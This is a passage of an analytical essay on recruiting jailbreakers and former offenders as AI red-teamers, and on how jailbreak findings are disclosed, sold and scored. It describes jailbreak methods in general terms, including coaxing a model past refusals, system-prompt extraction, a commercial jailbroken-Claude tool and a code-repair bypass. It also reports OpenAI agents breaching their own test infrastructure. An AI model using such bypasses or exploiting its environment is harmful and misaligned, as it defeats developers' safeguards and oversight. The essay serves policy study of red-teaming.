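
The evidence that people are better at finding new ideas is weaker and going out of date. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among their search program's attacks. By April 2026, Microsoft's agent was writing new attack programs, though largely from familiar parts. People also reuse familiar ideas, as the prompt-injection contest showed, so an agent doesn't have to be wholly original to replace most testers, though it would have to be more original to replace the few who find what everyone else misses.

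The best evidence for keeping skilled people comes from their work with agents. ARTEMIS found flaws it had missed once someone told it where to look, and Hacktron's team chose a promising target before asking Claude to inspect it. If agents can carry out the attacks, more people with clean records may be able to do the job, so an employer has less reason to accept someone risky for their technical ability alone. But someone with an unusual sense of where to look becomes more valuable, because agents can pursue many of that person's ideas at once. That advantage could shrink quickly as agents get better at choosing targets.

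A company that replaces risky people with AI agents still has to limit what those agents can reach. In May 2026, OpenAI's own agents found and exploited a flaw in the infrastructure for its cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

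## How often people with a record of attacks betray an employer

In the invented example of the developer and the jailbreaker, the decision depended on the assumption that the jailbreaker was 2 percentage points more likely than the next-best candidate to leak what they saw. Nobody has measured the real figure, for jailbreakers or for anyone else with a history of attacks. Court records describe serious betrayals by people with criminal records and equally serious ones by people without. Researchers have tracked large numbers of former offenders in ordinary jobs. Most did well, but few of those jobs gave them access to anything very valuable to steal.

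### Albert Gonzalez

In July 2003 a New York detective saw Albert Gonzalez withdrawing cash with one card after another and arrested him. Gonzalez was a moderator of ShadowCrew, the criminal forum that Brett Johnson helped run, and his computer held data on millions of card accounts, according to James Verini's profile in The EastAfrican, *The hacker who went into the cold* (2010). To avoid prosecution, he agreed to inform for the US Secret Service, which investigates financial crime. He persuaded ShadowCrew's members to communicate through a private network that agents were tapping under a court order. On 26 October 2004 he gathered his targets in an online chat while agents went to their homes, and by midnight 28 people had been arrested.

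By early 2006, Gonzalez was a paid Secret Service informant in Miami, and the agency had him speak at seminars and conferences. He was also running a crew that broke into retailers' networks, often from a car parked near a shop with weak wireless security. The U.S. Secret Service (2009) described its informant as the "mastermind" of the theft from the retail group TJX. The crew stole more than 40 million card numbers from retailers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Hacking Ring Sentenced for Massive Identity Thefts from Payment Processor* (2010). Gonzalez received concurrent sentences of 20 years and 20 years and one day. One judge added the day because Gonzalez had committed the crimes while working as an informant, RNZ (2010) reported.

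Gonzalez stole even though the Secret Service was paying him. An accomplice claimed that the agency gave him as much as $75,000 a year in cash, according to Consumerist's *TJX Hacker May Have Also Been Working For The Secret Service* (2010), though the agency would not comment. Gonzalez told Verini that he began stealing because the pay wasn't enough. He also wrote that his loyalty had "always been to the black-hat community", meaning hackers who break in without permission.

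The agent who knew Gonzalez best told Verini, "It seemed he was trying to do the right thing." This is a problem for Naaman Hart's proposal that an employer loosen its controls as a recruit earns trust. Gonzalez earned trust by doing genuinely excellent work, which showed that he was able and useful but not what he did in the evenings.

The case is weaker evidence against hiring former offenders than it first appears. The Secret Service recruited a man it had just caught with stolen accounts, and he had to choose between informing and being prosecuted. No AI developer recruits testers that way. As prosecutors described them, the thefts depended on retailers' poor security and not on anything the agency had let him see, so he could have committed them without the job.

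### Barry Minkow

Barry Minkow's second career gave him the means to commit new crimes. A court convicted him in December 1988 of running a Ponzi scheme through his carpet-cleaning company, ZZZZ Best, and he served about seven and a half years in prison. A San Diego church that knew his past hired him as its pastor in 1997. He then founded the Fraud Discovery Institute, a company that investigated businesses for fraud, and in 2006 the television programme *60 Minutes* featured his rehabilitation.

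In January 2009 Minkow began accusing the housebuilder Lennar of large-scale fraud. Someone in a dispute with Lennar over a land deal had hired him to put pressure on the company, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BARRY MINKOW SENTENCED TO FIVE YEARS’ IMPRISONMENT ON STOCK MANIPULATION CONSPIRACY* (2011). He took his false allegations to law enforcement contacts he had made as a fraud investigator. When he learned they had opened a criminal investigation, he used that knowledge to trade Lennar's shares. A judge sentenced him to five years in prison and ordered him to pay about $584 million in restitution.

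He had also embezzled more than $3 million from the church and its members, and spent some of the money on setting up the Fraud Discovery Institute and on a film about his life, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notorious Conman-Turned-Pastor Barry Minkow Sentenced To Five Years In Prison*. A second judge added five years to his prison sentence.

People knew Minkow's record, and it was the reason they listened to him. His reputation for having reformed was worth money, and he used it to get access to donors, journalists and investigators. An AI red team that hires a well-known former offender partly for their story of reform would be relying on the same kind of reputation.

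### Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter

The case of the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter is the closest to the one AI developers fear. In 2015 both pleaded guilty to wire fraud and computer crimes, including a conspiracy to break into the State Department's systems. They committed these crimes while working as contractors for federal agencies. Muneeb was sentenced to three years and three months, and Sohaib to two years.

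Opexus, a Washington company that provides software to more than 45 federal agencies, hired the brothers in 2023 and 2024. Its background checks covered only the previous seven years, so they missed the convictions. News reports of the case were easy to find by searching for the brothers' names, according to CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins accused of insider breach*.

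On 18 February 2025, after discovering Sohaib's conviction, Opexus fired both brothers in a video meeting without first cutting off their access. Muneeb was back in the network five minutes later. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion* reports that the brothers deleted about 96 databases of government information over the next few hours. A jury convicted Sohaib in May 2026 of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, trafficking in a password and illegally possessing a firearm. Muneeb had pleaded guilty in April to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, and the court has listed a sentencing hearing for 16 December 2026, according to the Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*.

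The brothers had begun abusing their access before they were fired, so the badly handled dismissal is only part of the story. On 1 February, at Muneeb's request, Sohaib looked up the password of a person who had filed a discrimination complaint through a government website that Opexus maintained. Someone then used the password to get into that person's email. Prosecutors also accused Muneeb of copying about 5,400 usernames and passwords to a computer he controlled.

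The Akhters again abused a contractor's access to government systems, in a job that gave them the same opportunity as before. An employer that knew about their 2015 convictions would have had good reason to refuse them this job, whatever it thought about former offenders in general. Opexus has since extended its checks to ten years. A ten-year check in 2023 would have found the convictions, but a strict ten-year limit would miss them if the Akhters applied today.

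Opexus told CyberScoop that the people responsible for hiring the brothers no longer work there. In February 2026, the chairman of the Senate HELP Committee (2026) wrote to the company's chief executive to ask how it had missed their convictions. Marcus Ranum warned of this kind of trouble, saying that such a hire is harder to explain if something goes wrong.

### Insiders whose records gave no warning

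In 2022 an employee who sorted incoming reports of flaws at HackerOne, the bug bounty platform, copied some of the reports and sent them to the affected customers under a false name, hoping for a second bounty. Vice reported that this worked in some cases. The employee had access to the reports for 80 days, from 4 April to 23 June, and contacted seven customers in that time, according to The Stack (2022).

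HackerOne has not named the employee or described their past, so the case isn't evidence for or against people with criminal records. It does show how an insider at a testing business can steal findings. The thief needed no special skill at breaking systems, because other people had already found the flaws. A customer grew suspicious of a report that closely resembled an earlier one and was written in threatening language. HackerOne then searched its access logs, found that only one employee had opened every report in question, and identified the culprit within 24 hours.

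A worse case involved ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In 2023 three American security professionals, Ryan Goldberg, Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino, attacked companies with BlackCat, a criminal group's ransomware. They agreed to give the group 20% of any ransom and split their share of about $1.2 million from one victim, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. Goldberg worked at the security company Sygnia, where he managed responses to break-ins. Martin and Martino worked at another company, DigitalMint, where they negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims. Goldberg and Martin each received four years in prison.

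Martino also betrayed five of his employer's clients. While negotiating for them, he secretly told the attackers how much each could pay and what its insurance would cover. The five clients paid a total of $75.3 million, according to CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months*. He was sentenced in July 2026.

Prosecutors mentioned no earlier convictions for any of the three. Martino had worked in security since at least 2015, including at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, and DigitalMint says it ran background checks. Yet court records show that he was already committing crimes when DigitalMint hired him in 2022. He hadn't been caught, so he looked like the kind of candidate that opponents of hiring hackers recommend, an experienced professional with a clean record.

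Martin's case raises a different problem, because DigitalMint hired him after the conspiracy had begun, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. The hire gave Martino an accomplice as a colleague. AI red teaming is a small field, and employers in small fields often hire people their staff know.

### Prior arrests among insiders

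Cases like these can't give a rate, because prosecutors don't report on former offenders who never betrayed an employer. Studies of many insider attacks are a better start. The best known come from CERT, a security research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, which worked on them with the Secret Service.

*Computer System Sabotage in Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (Keeney, Kowalski et al., 2005) examined 49 incidents in which insiders damaged their organisation's systems or data, and found that 30% of the insiders had a previous arrest. A year earlier, Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues had studied 23 incidents in banking and finance, mostly frauds, and found that 27% of the insiders did.

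Whether those figures are a reason to reject applicants with an arrest record depends on how many employees who never attack their employer have one too. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, ten of whom will one day attack it, and three of those ten have a prior arrest.

chance that someone with an arrest attacks = attackers with an arrest ÷ all staff with an arrest

If 30% of the other 9,990 employees also have an arrest, that is 2,997 people, and the chance that an employee with an arrest betrays the company is 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%. The chance for an employee without an arrest is 7 ÷ 7,000, which is also 0.1%, so knowing about an arrest doesn't help the company predict betrayal. It would help if only 10% of the other employees had an arrest.

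| | 30% of other staff have an arrest | 10% of other staff have an arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers with an arrest | 3 | 3 |
| Other staff with an arrest | 2,997 | 999 |
| Chance of attack, with an arrest | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| Chance of attack, without an arrest | 0.10% | 0.08% |

An employee with an arrest is now nearly four times as likely to attack as one without. But a company that refused everyone with an arrest would turn away 999 harmless people to avoid three attackers, and it would still hire the other seven.

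The CERT studies had no comparison group, so they can't show which column is closer to the truth. Brame, Turner and colleagues estimated in *Cumulative Prevalence of Arrest From Ages 8 to 23 in a National Sample* (2012) that about 30% of young Americans had been arrested for something more serious than a traffic offence by the age of 23, which seems to match the first column. But nearly all the saboteurs were men, and men have more arrests than women, so 30% would be low for such a group. On the other hand, people in technical jobs have usually passed some screening and probably have fewer arrests than the public. Nobody knows how large either effect is.

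The kind of record also matters. The arrests that Keeney and colleagues listed were for violence, alcohol or drugs, and theft. A conviction for breaking into computers is much rarer, so it could be more informative. To continue the invented example, suppose that 2% of insider attackers have such a conviction but only 0.1% of other staff do. An employee with the conviction would then have about a 2% chance of attacking, roughly twenty times the average. A conviction for hacking a client's systems should therefore be counted separately from a bar fight at 19.

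These differences are large enough to reverse the earlier hiring decision. With $200,000 of extra findings to gain and $50 million to lose from a leak, the developer should accept up to 0.4 percentage points of extra risk. In the table's second column, an arrest adds about 0.22 points, or $110,000 in expected losses, so the developer should hire. The computer crime conviction adds about 1.9 points, or more than $900,000, so the developer should not hire. All these inputs are invented, and a real developer would also have to guess them.

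Keeney and colleagues also found that an event at work, such as a dismissal, dispute or demotion, triggered the sabotage in 92% of cases. More than half of the attackers had already left the organisation when they struck. The Akhters fit this pattern better than they fit any theory about former offenders. The base-rate problem applies here too, since most people who lose a job don't retaliate. But an employer doesn't need to predict who will if it closes all of an employee's accounts before the dismissal meeting.

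### How the risk changes with time

The age of a record affects its value as evidence. In *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, Blumstein and Nakamura (2009) studied when an old arrest stops being useful to an employer. They followed about 88,000 people first arrested in New York State in 1980. Among those who had not been arrested again by the start of each later year, they calculated the share arrested during that year. They compared this share with the arrest rate among people of the same age in the general population.

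The risk started high and fell steadily. For people first arrested at 18, it reached the general population's level after 7.7 years if the arrest was for robbery, 4.3 years for aggravated assault and 3.8 years for burglary. The general population includes many people who have been arrested. The risk eventually came close to that of people with no arrests but remained a little higher.

This is a good argument against permanent exclusion and some support for background checks that look back a limited number of years. It is weaker evidence about computer criminals, because the people in the study were young when police first arrested them, in a year when few households had a computer. Much of the fall in risk may come from growing out of street crime. Fraud and hacking don't require a young man's strength or recklessness, and Minkow was in his forties when he attacked Lennar.

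Blumstein and Nakamura's count of clean years can also miss crimes, because they could see only arrests. Arrests may be a good enough measure for robbery, since victims know they have been robbed and often report it, but embezzlers and hackers can work for years before anyone notices. Minkow appeared law-abiding for more than a decade while he stole from his church. Anyone judging Gonzalez by his arrests would have dated his last offence to 2003 and thought him less and less dangerous after that.

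### How former offenders do at work

An arrest rate covers a person's whole life, but an employer mainly wants to know how they will behave at work. The largest study of this is *Does a Criminal Past Predict Worker Performance?* (Lundquist, Pager and Strader, 2018), which followed 1.3 million people who enlisted in the US military between 2002 and 2009. The military can admit recruits with felony records by granting a waiver. Recruits with felony-level records were no more likely than others to be discharged for the kinds of misconduct employers fear. They also won promotion faster and reached higher ranks.

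To get a felony waiver, these recruits had to pass a review of their whole history, including references and what they had done since the offence, and many applicants presumably failed. The finding therefore applies to former offenders who pass a demanding individual assessment, as Bruce Schneier recommended, and may not hold for an employer that simply stops asking about convictions. Soldiers also live under close supervision and can't easily quit, while a contractor testing an unguarded model from home has much more freedom.

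Minor, Persico and Weiss found more mixed results in *Criminal background and job performance* (2018), a study of call-centre workers at a recruitment consultancy's clients. Employees with criminal records stayed longer and were less likely to resign, which saved their employers money on recruitment and training. In customer service, they were at most slightly more likely than colleagues to lose their jobs through misconduct, but the difference was clearer in sales. The researchers used the workers' personality tests to check whether sales had attracted worse people, and the results suggested that the job itself was the cause.

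If they are right, a former offender may be a safe hire in one role and a poor one in another at the same company. This matters for AI red teams, where one tester may grade transcripts from a public chatbot while another has broad access to internal systems. But misconduct at a call centre is mostly things like cheating on sales or abusing customers. An employer can tolerate a modest increase in that, but a similar increase in the risk of someone stealing a model would be more serious.

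Evidence about computer offenders is scarce. *Cyber-Offending and Traditional Offending over the Life-Course* (Weulen Kranenbarg, Ruiter and colleagues, 2018) used Dutch records from 2000 to 2012 to compare 870 people suspected of computer crimes with more than a million suspected of other offences. It compared each person's offending across years, which removes the effect of fixed traits such as upbringing. People in both groups offended less in years when they lived with family. Traditional offenders also offended less in years when they had a job, but the study found no significant reduction among computer offenders. The researchers suggested that work and education can supply the skills and opportunity for computer crime.

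With only 870 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Police also identify only a small share of computer crime, and the offenders they catch may be unusual. Still, the study is some evidence against the hope, expressed by one of Schneier's readers, that a job will keep a hacker out of trouble. So is the case of Gonzalez, who had a paid role, interesting work and the respect of his colleagues.

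### Computer offenders with deep access

None of this research measures the event that an AI developer would most want to prevent, a rare and very damaging betrayal by someone with deep access. Developers are also unlikely to learn its frequency from their own experience. Suppose, as in the table, that each recruit from one group has a 0.30% chance of attacking and each recruit from another has a 0.08% chance. A developer that hired 100 people from the riskier group would have a 74% chance of seeing no attack at all (0.997^100). With 100 from the safer group, the chance would be 92%. A developer that hired 100 former offenders and saw no attack would therefore have little evidence about which rate applied to them, and no AI red team is likely to employ close to that many.

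The low rate of betrayal also limits what satisfied employers' remarks can prove. Sam Curry of Cybereason would probably have had the same good experience with former adversaries even if they were several times as likely as other employees to betray an employer, because the risk would still be small.

A better estimate would require a count of people with computer crime convictions in jobs with privileged access, and of colleagues in similar jobs without convictions. Employers would also have to report betrayals they would rather not disclose. HackerOne published its own incident, but a company that catches an employee copying files may prefer to let the employee resign quietly. Employers that watch staff with known records more closely will catch more of their misconduct, which would make those staff seem worse than their colleagues even if they weren't.

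There is even less evidence about independent jailbreakers. None of the studies counts people who have only broken a chatbot's terms of service, because that doesn't lead to an arrest. Such people have shown that they will ignore a company's rules, usually in public and often for no money, whereas the Akhters, Minkow and Gonzalez had all stolen or defrauded before the betrayals they are known for.

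According to Verini, Gonzalez had broken into NASA's systems by the age of 14, received a visit from the FBI at school, and went on to gather a group of hackers who were curious and disliked authority. That description would fit many people who later had honest careers in security, and it would also fit some jailbreakers. It is not known how many such people turn to theft. The companies that run private bounties could best find out, by comparing how often participants with and without a history of unauthorised jailbreaking break their confidentiality agreements.

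## What jailbreakers do with their findings, recruited or not

Someone who finds a jailbreak can report it privately, publish it, sell it or use it to do harm, and can do more than one of these. Even after reporting it and losing their account, they still know what worked. A developer that recruits independent jailbreakers hopes to make private reports more likely and the other outcomes less likely.

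That change may be worth money in addition to the findings themselves. Suppose an unrecruited jailbreaker has a 60% chance of publishing a serious jailbreak, which would cost the developer $100,000 in emergency repairs and lost business. If recruiting them cuts the chance to 10%, the developer saves:

fall in the chance of publication × cost of publication = 0.5 × $100,000 = $50,000

If there is a 50% chance that someone else would publish the same technique anyway, the saving falls to $25,000. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The evidence consists of a few well-documented cases.

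### Testers who leaked, and testers who didn't

On 26 November 2024 a group of artists opened Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, to the public. OpenAI had offered early access to about 300 artists, and the group wrote in an open letter that the company had promised to make them "early testers, red teamers and creative partners". They objected to doing unpaid work for a company worth $150 billion and to needing its approval to share videos. Elwes (2024), one of the organisers, recalled in *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* that the protesters knowingly gave up their own access and any future work with OpenAI. Visitors made 217 videos in the three hours before the company shut off access.

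OpenAI had expected the artists testing Sora to keep confidential details private, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). The artists leaked only access to the model. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, pointed out that leaking the model itself would have been much more damaging. OpenAI could end this leak by switching off a connection, but that wouldn't have worked if the artists had posted a jailbreak.

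Published accounts don't suggest that OpenAI chose the Sora artists for their skill at breaking rules. Like many of the insiders in the CERT sabotage studies, they had a grievance about the work. They were also part of a large programme in which one person's access was enough for a leak. If each of 300 testers had an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 95% (1 − 0.99^300). With ten testers it would be about 10%. The artists acted together, so their decisions weren't independent, but a company that recruits hundreds of people should plan for a leak even if it trusts nearly all of them.

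Tech.co's *Artists Leak OpenAI Sora Model in Protest at “Unpaid Labor”* noted that The Washington Post called this protest unusual because companies tightly control early testers' feedback and harsh criticism seldom becomes public. That suggests that testers usually keep their promises, but also that the promises can hide fair criticism along with dangerous details.

Government testers have found a compromise between publishing jailbreaks and keeping them secret. The UK AI Security Institute jailbroke Claude Fable 5 within hours in single exchanges and within days in longer agent tasks, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank. Anthropic disclosed this in the document it released with the model, so the public learned that the safeguards could fail but not how to defeat them. But in February 2026 the institute also published a general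 method for finding jailbreaks, which CNAS credits with starting "a new era of easier jailbreak discovery". Recruiting testers therefore doesn't rule out publication, even when they work for a government.

### Pliny's claim about Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, whose hacking abilities Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Fable 5 came with filters called classifiers, which divert dangerous requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

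Soon after the release, Pliny announced on X that Fable 5 had been "liberated". As evidence, Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Pliny also posted what was supposedly the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its behaviour.

Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak. It told SecurityWeek that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already public. It defines a true jailbreak as one that gets past the core safeguards and gives meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. The company said that coaxing a model to continue after it has refused is a known weakness of nearly all language models and doesn't disable the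 classifiers.

Pliny counted it as a success when the model discussed something it had been trained to decline, whereas Anthropic counted only attacks that gave the user a dangerous capability. Refusal training is one of a model's safeguards, so if Fable 5 produced any of those answers after refusing, Pliny had jailbroken it in the ordinary sense, though perhaps not in a way that mattered much. Anthropic itself later used the word more broadly. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published three weeks after the release, distinguished minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks and placed those reported by then in the minor category.

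Each side had an interest in its own definition, since Pliny leads a group that sells testing and Anthropic had a new product to defend. Outsiders could see the screenshots but not the company's records, so they couldn't check which model had written what. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days", but didn't discuss how serious the bypass was. If Pliny had been working under contract, the two sides could have compared full transcripts, but the public might never have heard about the disagreement.

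### Jailbreaks for sale

On 31 March 2026, someone using the name Trim posted a tutorial on bypassing Claude Opus's safeguards to a Russian-language forum. By 21 June, Trim was offering a commercial product that scans websites for weaknesses and has the jailbreaks built in. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reported that Trim had built it around a $4 grey-market Claude access key. The product combined two AI models with 14 ordinary scanning tools, and Trim advertised a finished report on any target in under ten minutes.

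Criminals could use such a service, as could penetration testers hired to test a website. Researchers at the security company Cato Networks, who found the posts, describe Trim as a cybercriminal, but Mascellino reports no specific attack made with the product. Trim gave the method away before selling a tool based on it, so the free tutorial may have advertised the tool. Pliny's free jailbreaks probably advertise BT6's legal business in a similar way.

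Trim said that part of the product came from a leaked Fable 5 system prompt. Pliny had posted an alleged copy in June, but this doesn't prove that publication helps criminals, because Trim could have got the prompt elsewhere. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) reports that on 10 June a user of another criminal forum claimed to have extracted the prompt and shared a complete jailbreak file. Cato thinks that the exact wording of a system prompt helps attackers plan around it, whereas Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't treat their exposure as a cybersecurity risk.

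ZeroFox, a security company, also found someone on Telegram offering jailbreaks for nearly all the major models. It found no such offers for Fable 5 a week after the model's release. Anonymous sellers' claims are poor evidence that a jailbreak works, since buyers have few remedies if it doesn't.

In December 2024, Microsoft filed suit in Virginia against a larger operation, which it calls Storm-2139. In February 2025 it named four defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft alleged that the group had collected customers' login credentials from public sources, used them to enter accounts with access to AI services, and altered what the services would do. Members then resold the access with instructions for making harmful material, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

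Microsoft divided the people involved into creators who built the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users who made the images. The users needed little skill because they bought the tools from others. A company that recruited a talented creator early enough might prevent harm by many people who couldn't have built the tools themselves. But another creator might have built them instead, and the group also depended on stolen credentials, which a red team hired to test a model's refusals wouldn't protect.

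Someone who sells a jailbreak to a bounty programme can also sell it on Telegram the same day. A confidentiality agreement makes this riskier for sellers whose names the company knows, but fixing the flaw is more reliable because it makes the jailbreak worthless to every buyer. Recruitment is therefore most likely to reduce sales and misuse when the developer fixes flaws quickly.

### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

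The most damaging episode for a developer so far began with a private report to Anthropic from Amazon, one of its largest investors. In the days after Fable 5's release, Amazon researchers found a way to get information from the model that its safeguards should have blocked. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). It is unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites an anonymous source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

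On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

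Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 pm giving it 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, with no details of the threat. At 5:21 pm the company received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic.

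Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone. Willison was testing the connection every minute or so and lost access at 9:59 pm (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic said the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same flaws. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

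Anthropic had shared Amazon's paper with the bug bounty specialist Katie Moussouris, who described it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, on the website of her company, Luta Security. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to do ordinary repair work on it, and the researchers then manually turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris thought this was exactly what defenders need from a model and didn't consider it a bypass. She said that no one could remove the ability without making the model worse at defence.

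Moussouris's assessment deserves more weight than most because she had read the paper, though Anthropic had chosen her to read it. CyberScoop reported that dozens of security experts signed a letter asking the government to "Free Fable", but Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had seen the evidence. The signatures show how much the profession values such models, but they don't show how dangerous the finding was.

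Anthropic later ran its own comparison and reported that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Moussouris had been wrong to say that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", but right that fixing it would hinder defenders. Moussouris was still complaining about "trigger-happy guardrails" in July.

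Sources disagree about which finding caused the shutdown. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, blamed Pliny's viral post. But Anthropic and the reporters who spoke to people involved all trace the directive to Amazon's report. If they are right, Pliny's public post did less damage to Anthropic's business than the report that Amazon, a partner, shared with the company and a few officials.

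Anthropic might have avoided this by using testers who had promised to report only to Anthropic. But if the flaw had been as dangerous as officials feared, that promise would have kept the government from learning about it. One source close to the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the flaw or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. A confidential report protects the public only if the developer takes it seriously, and a developer with a new product has a motive to underestimate its flaws.

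CNAS proposed that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, and the National Security Agency set up a standing process for jailbreak reports. The two would reproduce each jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and judge its severity before anyone decided how to respond. Anthropic has promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks. A recruited tester's report could then reach officials without the tester breaking a contract or knowing a cabinet secretary.

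### Scoring a jailbreak's severity

After the shutdown, Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The version it published in early July, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a provisional level.

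| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models can do the same | It speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack it works for | A single flaw | Many targets or methods |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
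| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or easy to find |

Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is automatically CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw before then, the capability gain would have been large. Every security scanner now detects it, so a jailbreak that led a model to it today would score zero. Amazon's finding would probably be CJS-0 or close to it, since every model Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit.

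That verdict favors Anthropic, which drafted the scale after losing an argument about that finding. But CNAS had reached a similar principle in an earlier proposal. The proposal's four axes include how dangerous the information is, and capabilities that are already available score low. CNAS differs mainly in wanting government agencies to do the scoring and in asking whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in long tasks by AI agents.

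Anthropic's draft scores a technique's discoverability by how easily an attacker could obtain it. The score is zero if a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential, because only the reporter and the developer know it. If the reporter posts it online, the score rises to the maximum. The finder's choice between reporting privately and publishing therefore affects the finding's severity rating.

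This gives developers another reason to recruit skilled jailbreakers, since a finding from a trusted tester poses less immediate danger than the same finding in a public post. However, the draft doesn't define who counts as trusted. A pseudonymous jailbreaker might be discreet but unable to prove it, and a salaried tester whom the developer trusts might soon leave angry and disclose their findings.

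Secrecy also doesn't stop someone else from finding the same technique. The draft gives a full score to a jailbreak "so easy to find that it might as well be public", but it also allows a zero for one that a trusted reporter keeps secret. A jailbreak can meet both conditions. The full score seems safer, because attackers could find the jailbreak even if the reporter never shares it. A low score could also lead the developer to postpone a repair, giving others more time to find the flaw. Assessors can raise a level when they think the formula underestimates the risk, but they can't lower it.

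### Secrecy, publication and safe harbour

The case for publication is that it forces companies to act, as Bruce Schneier thought the L0pht's tools had done, and lets others check their claims. In the Fable 5 dispute, much of the confusion arose because few people outside Amazon, Anthropic and the government could read the report. Publishing the full method would have cleared up that confusion, but it would also have given the method to people like Trim.

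Someone who finds a flaw can often publish that it exists, which model it affects and how serious it is, while keeping the working prompt private until the developer has fixed it. The UK institute's findings on Fable 5 reached the public in roughly this form. Withholding the prompt works less well for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't fix copies on other people's computers.

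Private collections of jailbreaks can also be useful. 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers to report AI flaws, keeps a catalogue of techniques and tries them all on each new model. Hall reported that 130 of them had worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The shutdown cut the Fable 5 test short, and researchers may have found many of the techniques on older models, which would make newer models look stronger. Still, the decline suggests that developers can make old attacks less effective without all of them becoming public.

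An unrecruited jailbreaker who privately reports a jailbreak to a company may be admitting to a breach of its terms of service. In their 2024 paper *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that the threat of account bans and lawsuits discourages useful research. They asked developers for a safe harbour made up of two promises. The legal promise would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed the rules for disclosing flaws, and the technical one would protect them from losing their accounts.

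A safe harbour gives a developer some of the benefits of recruitment without a job, a contract or extra access. It could bring in reports from careful people who would otherwise stay silent. It wouldn't protect anyone who stole credentials or sold access, as Microsoft says Storm-2139 did. Cases between these two are harder to judge, because someone the company catches making a weapon might claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other independent bodies could help decide who qualifies, so that developers wouldn't choose only friendly critics.

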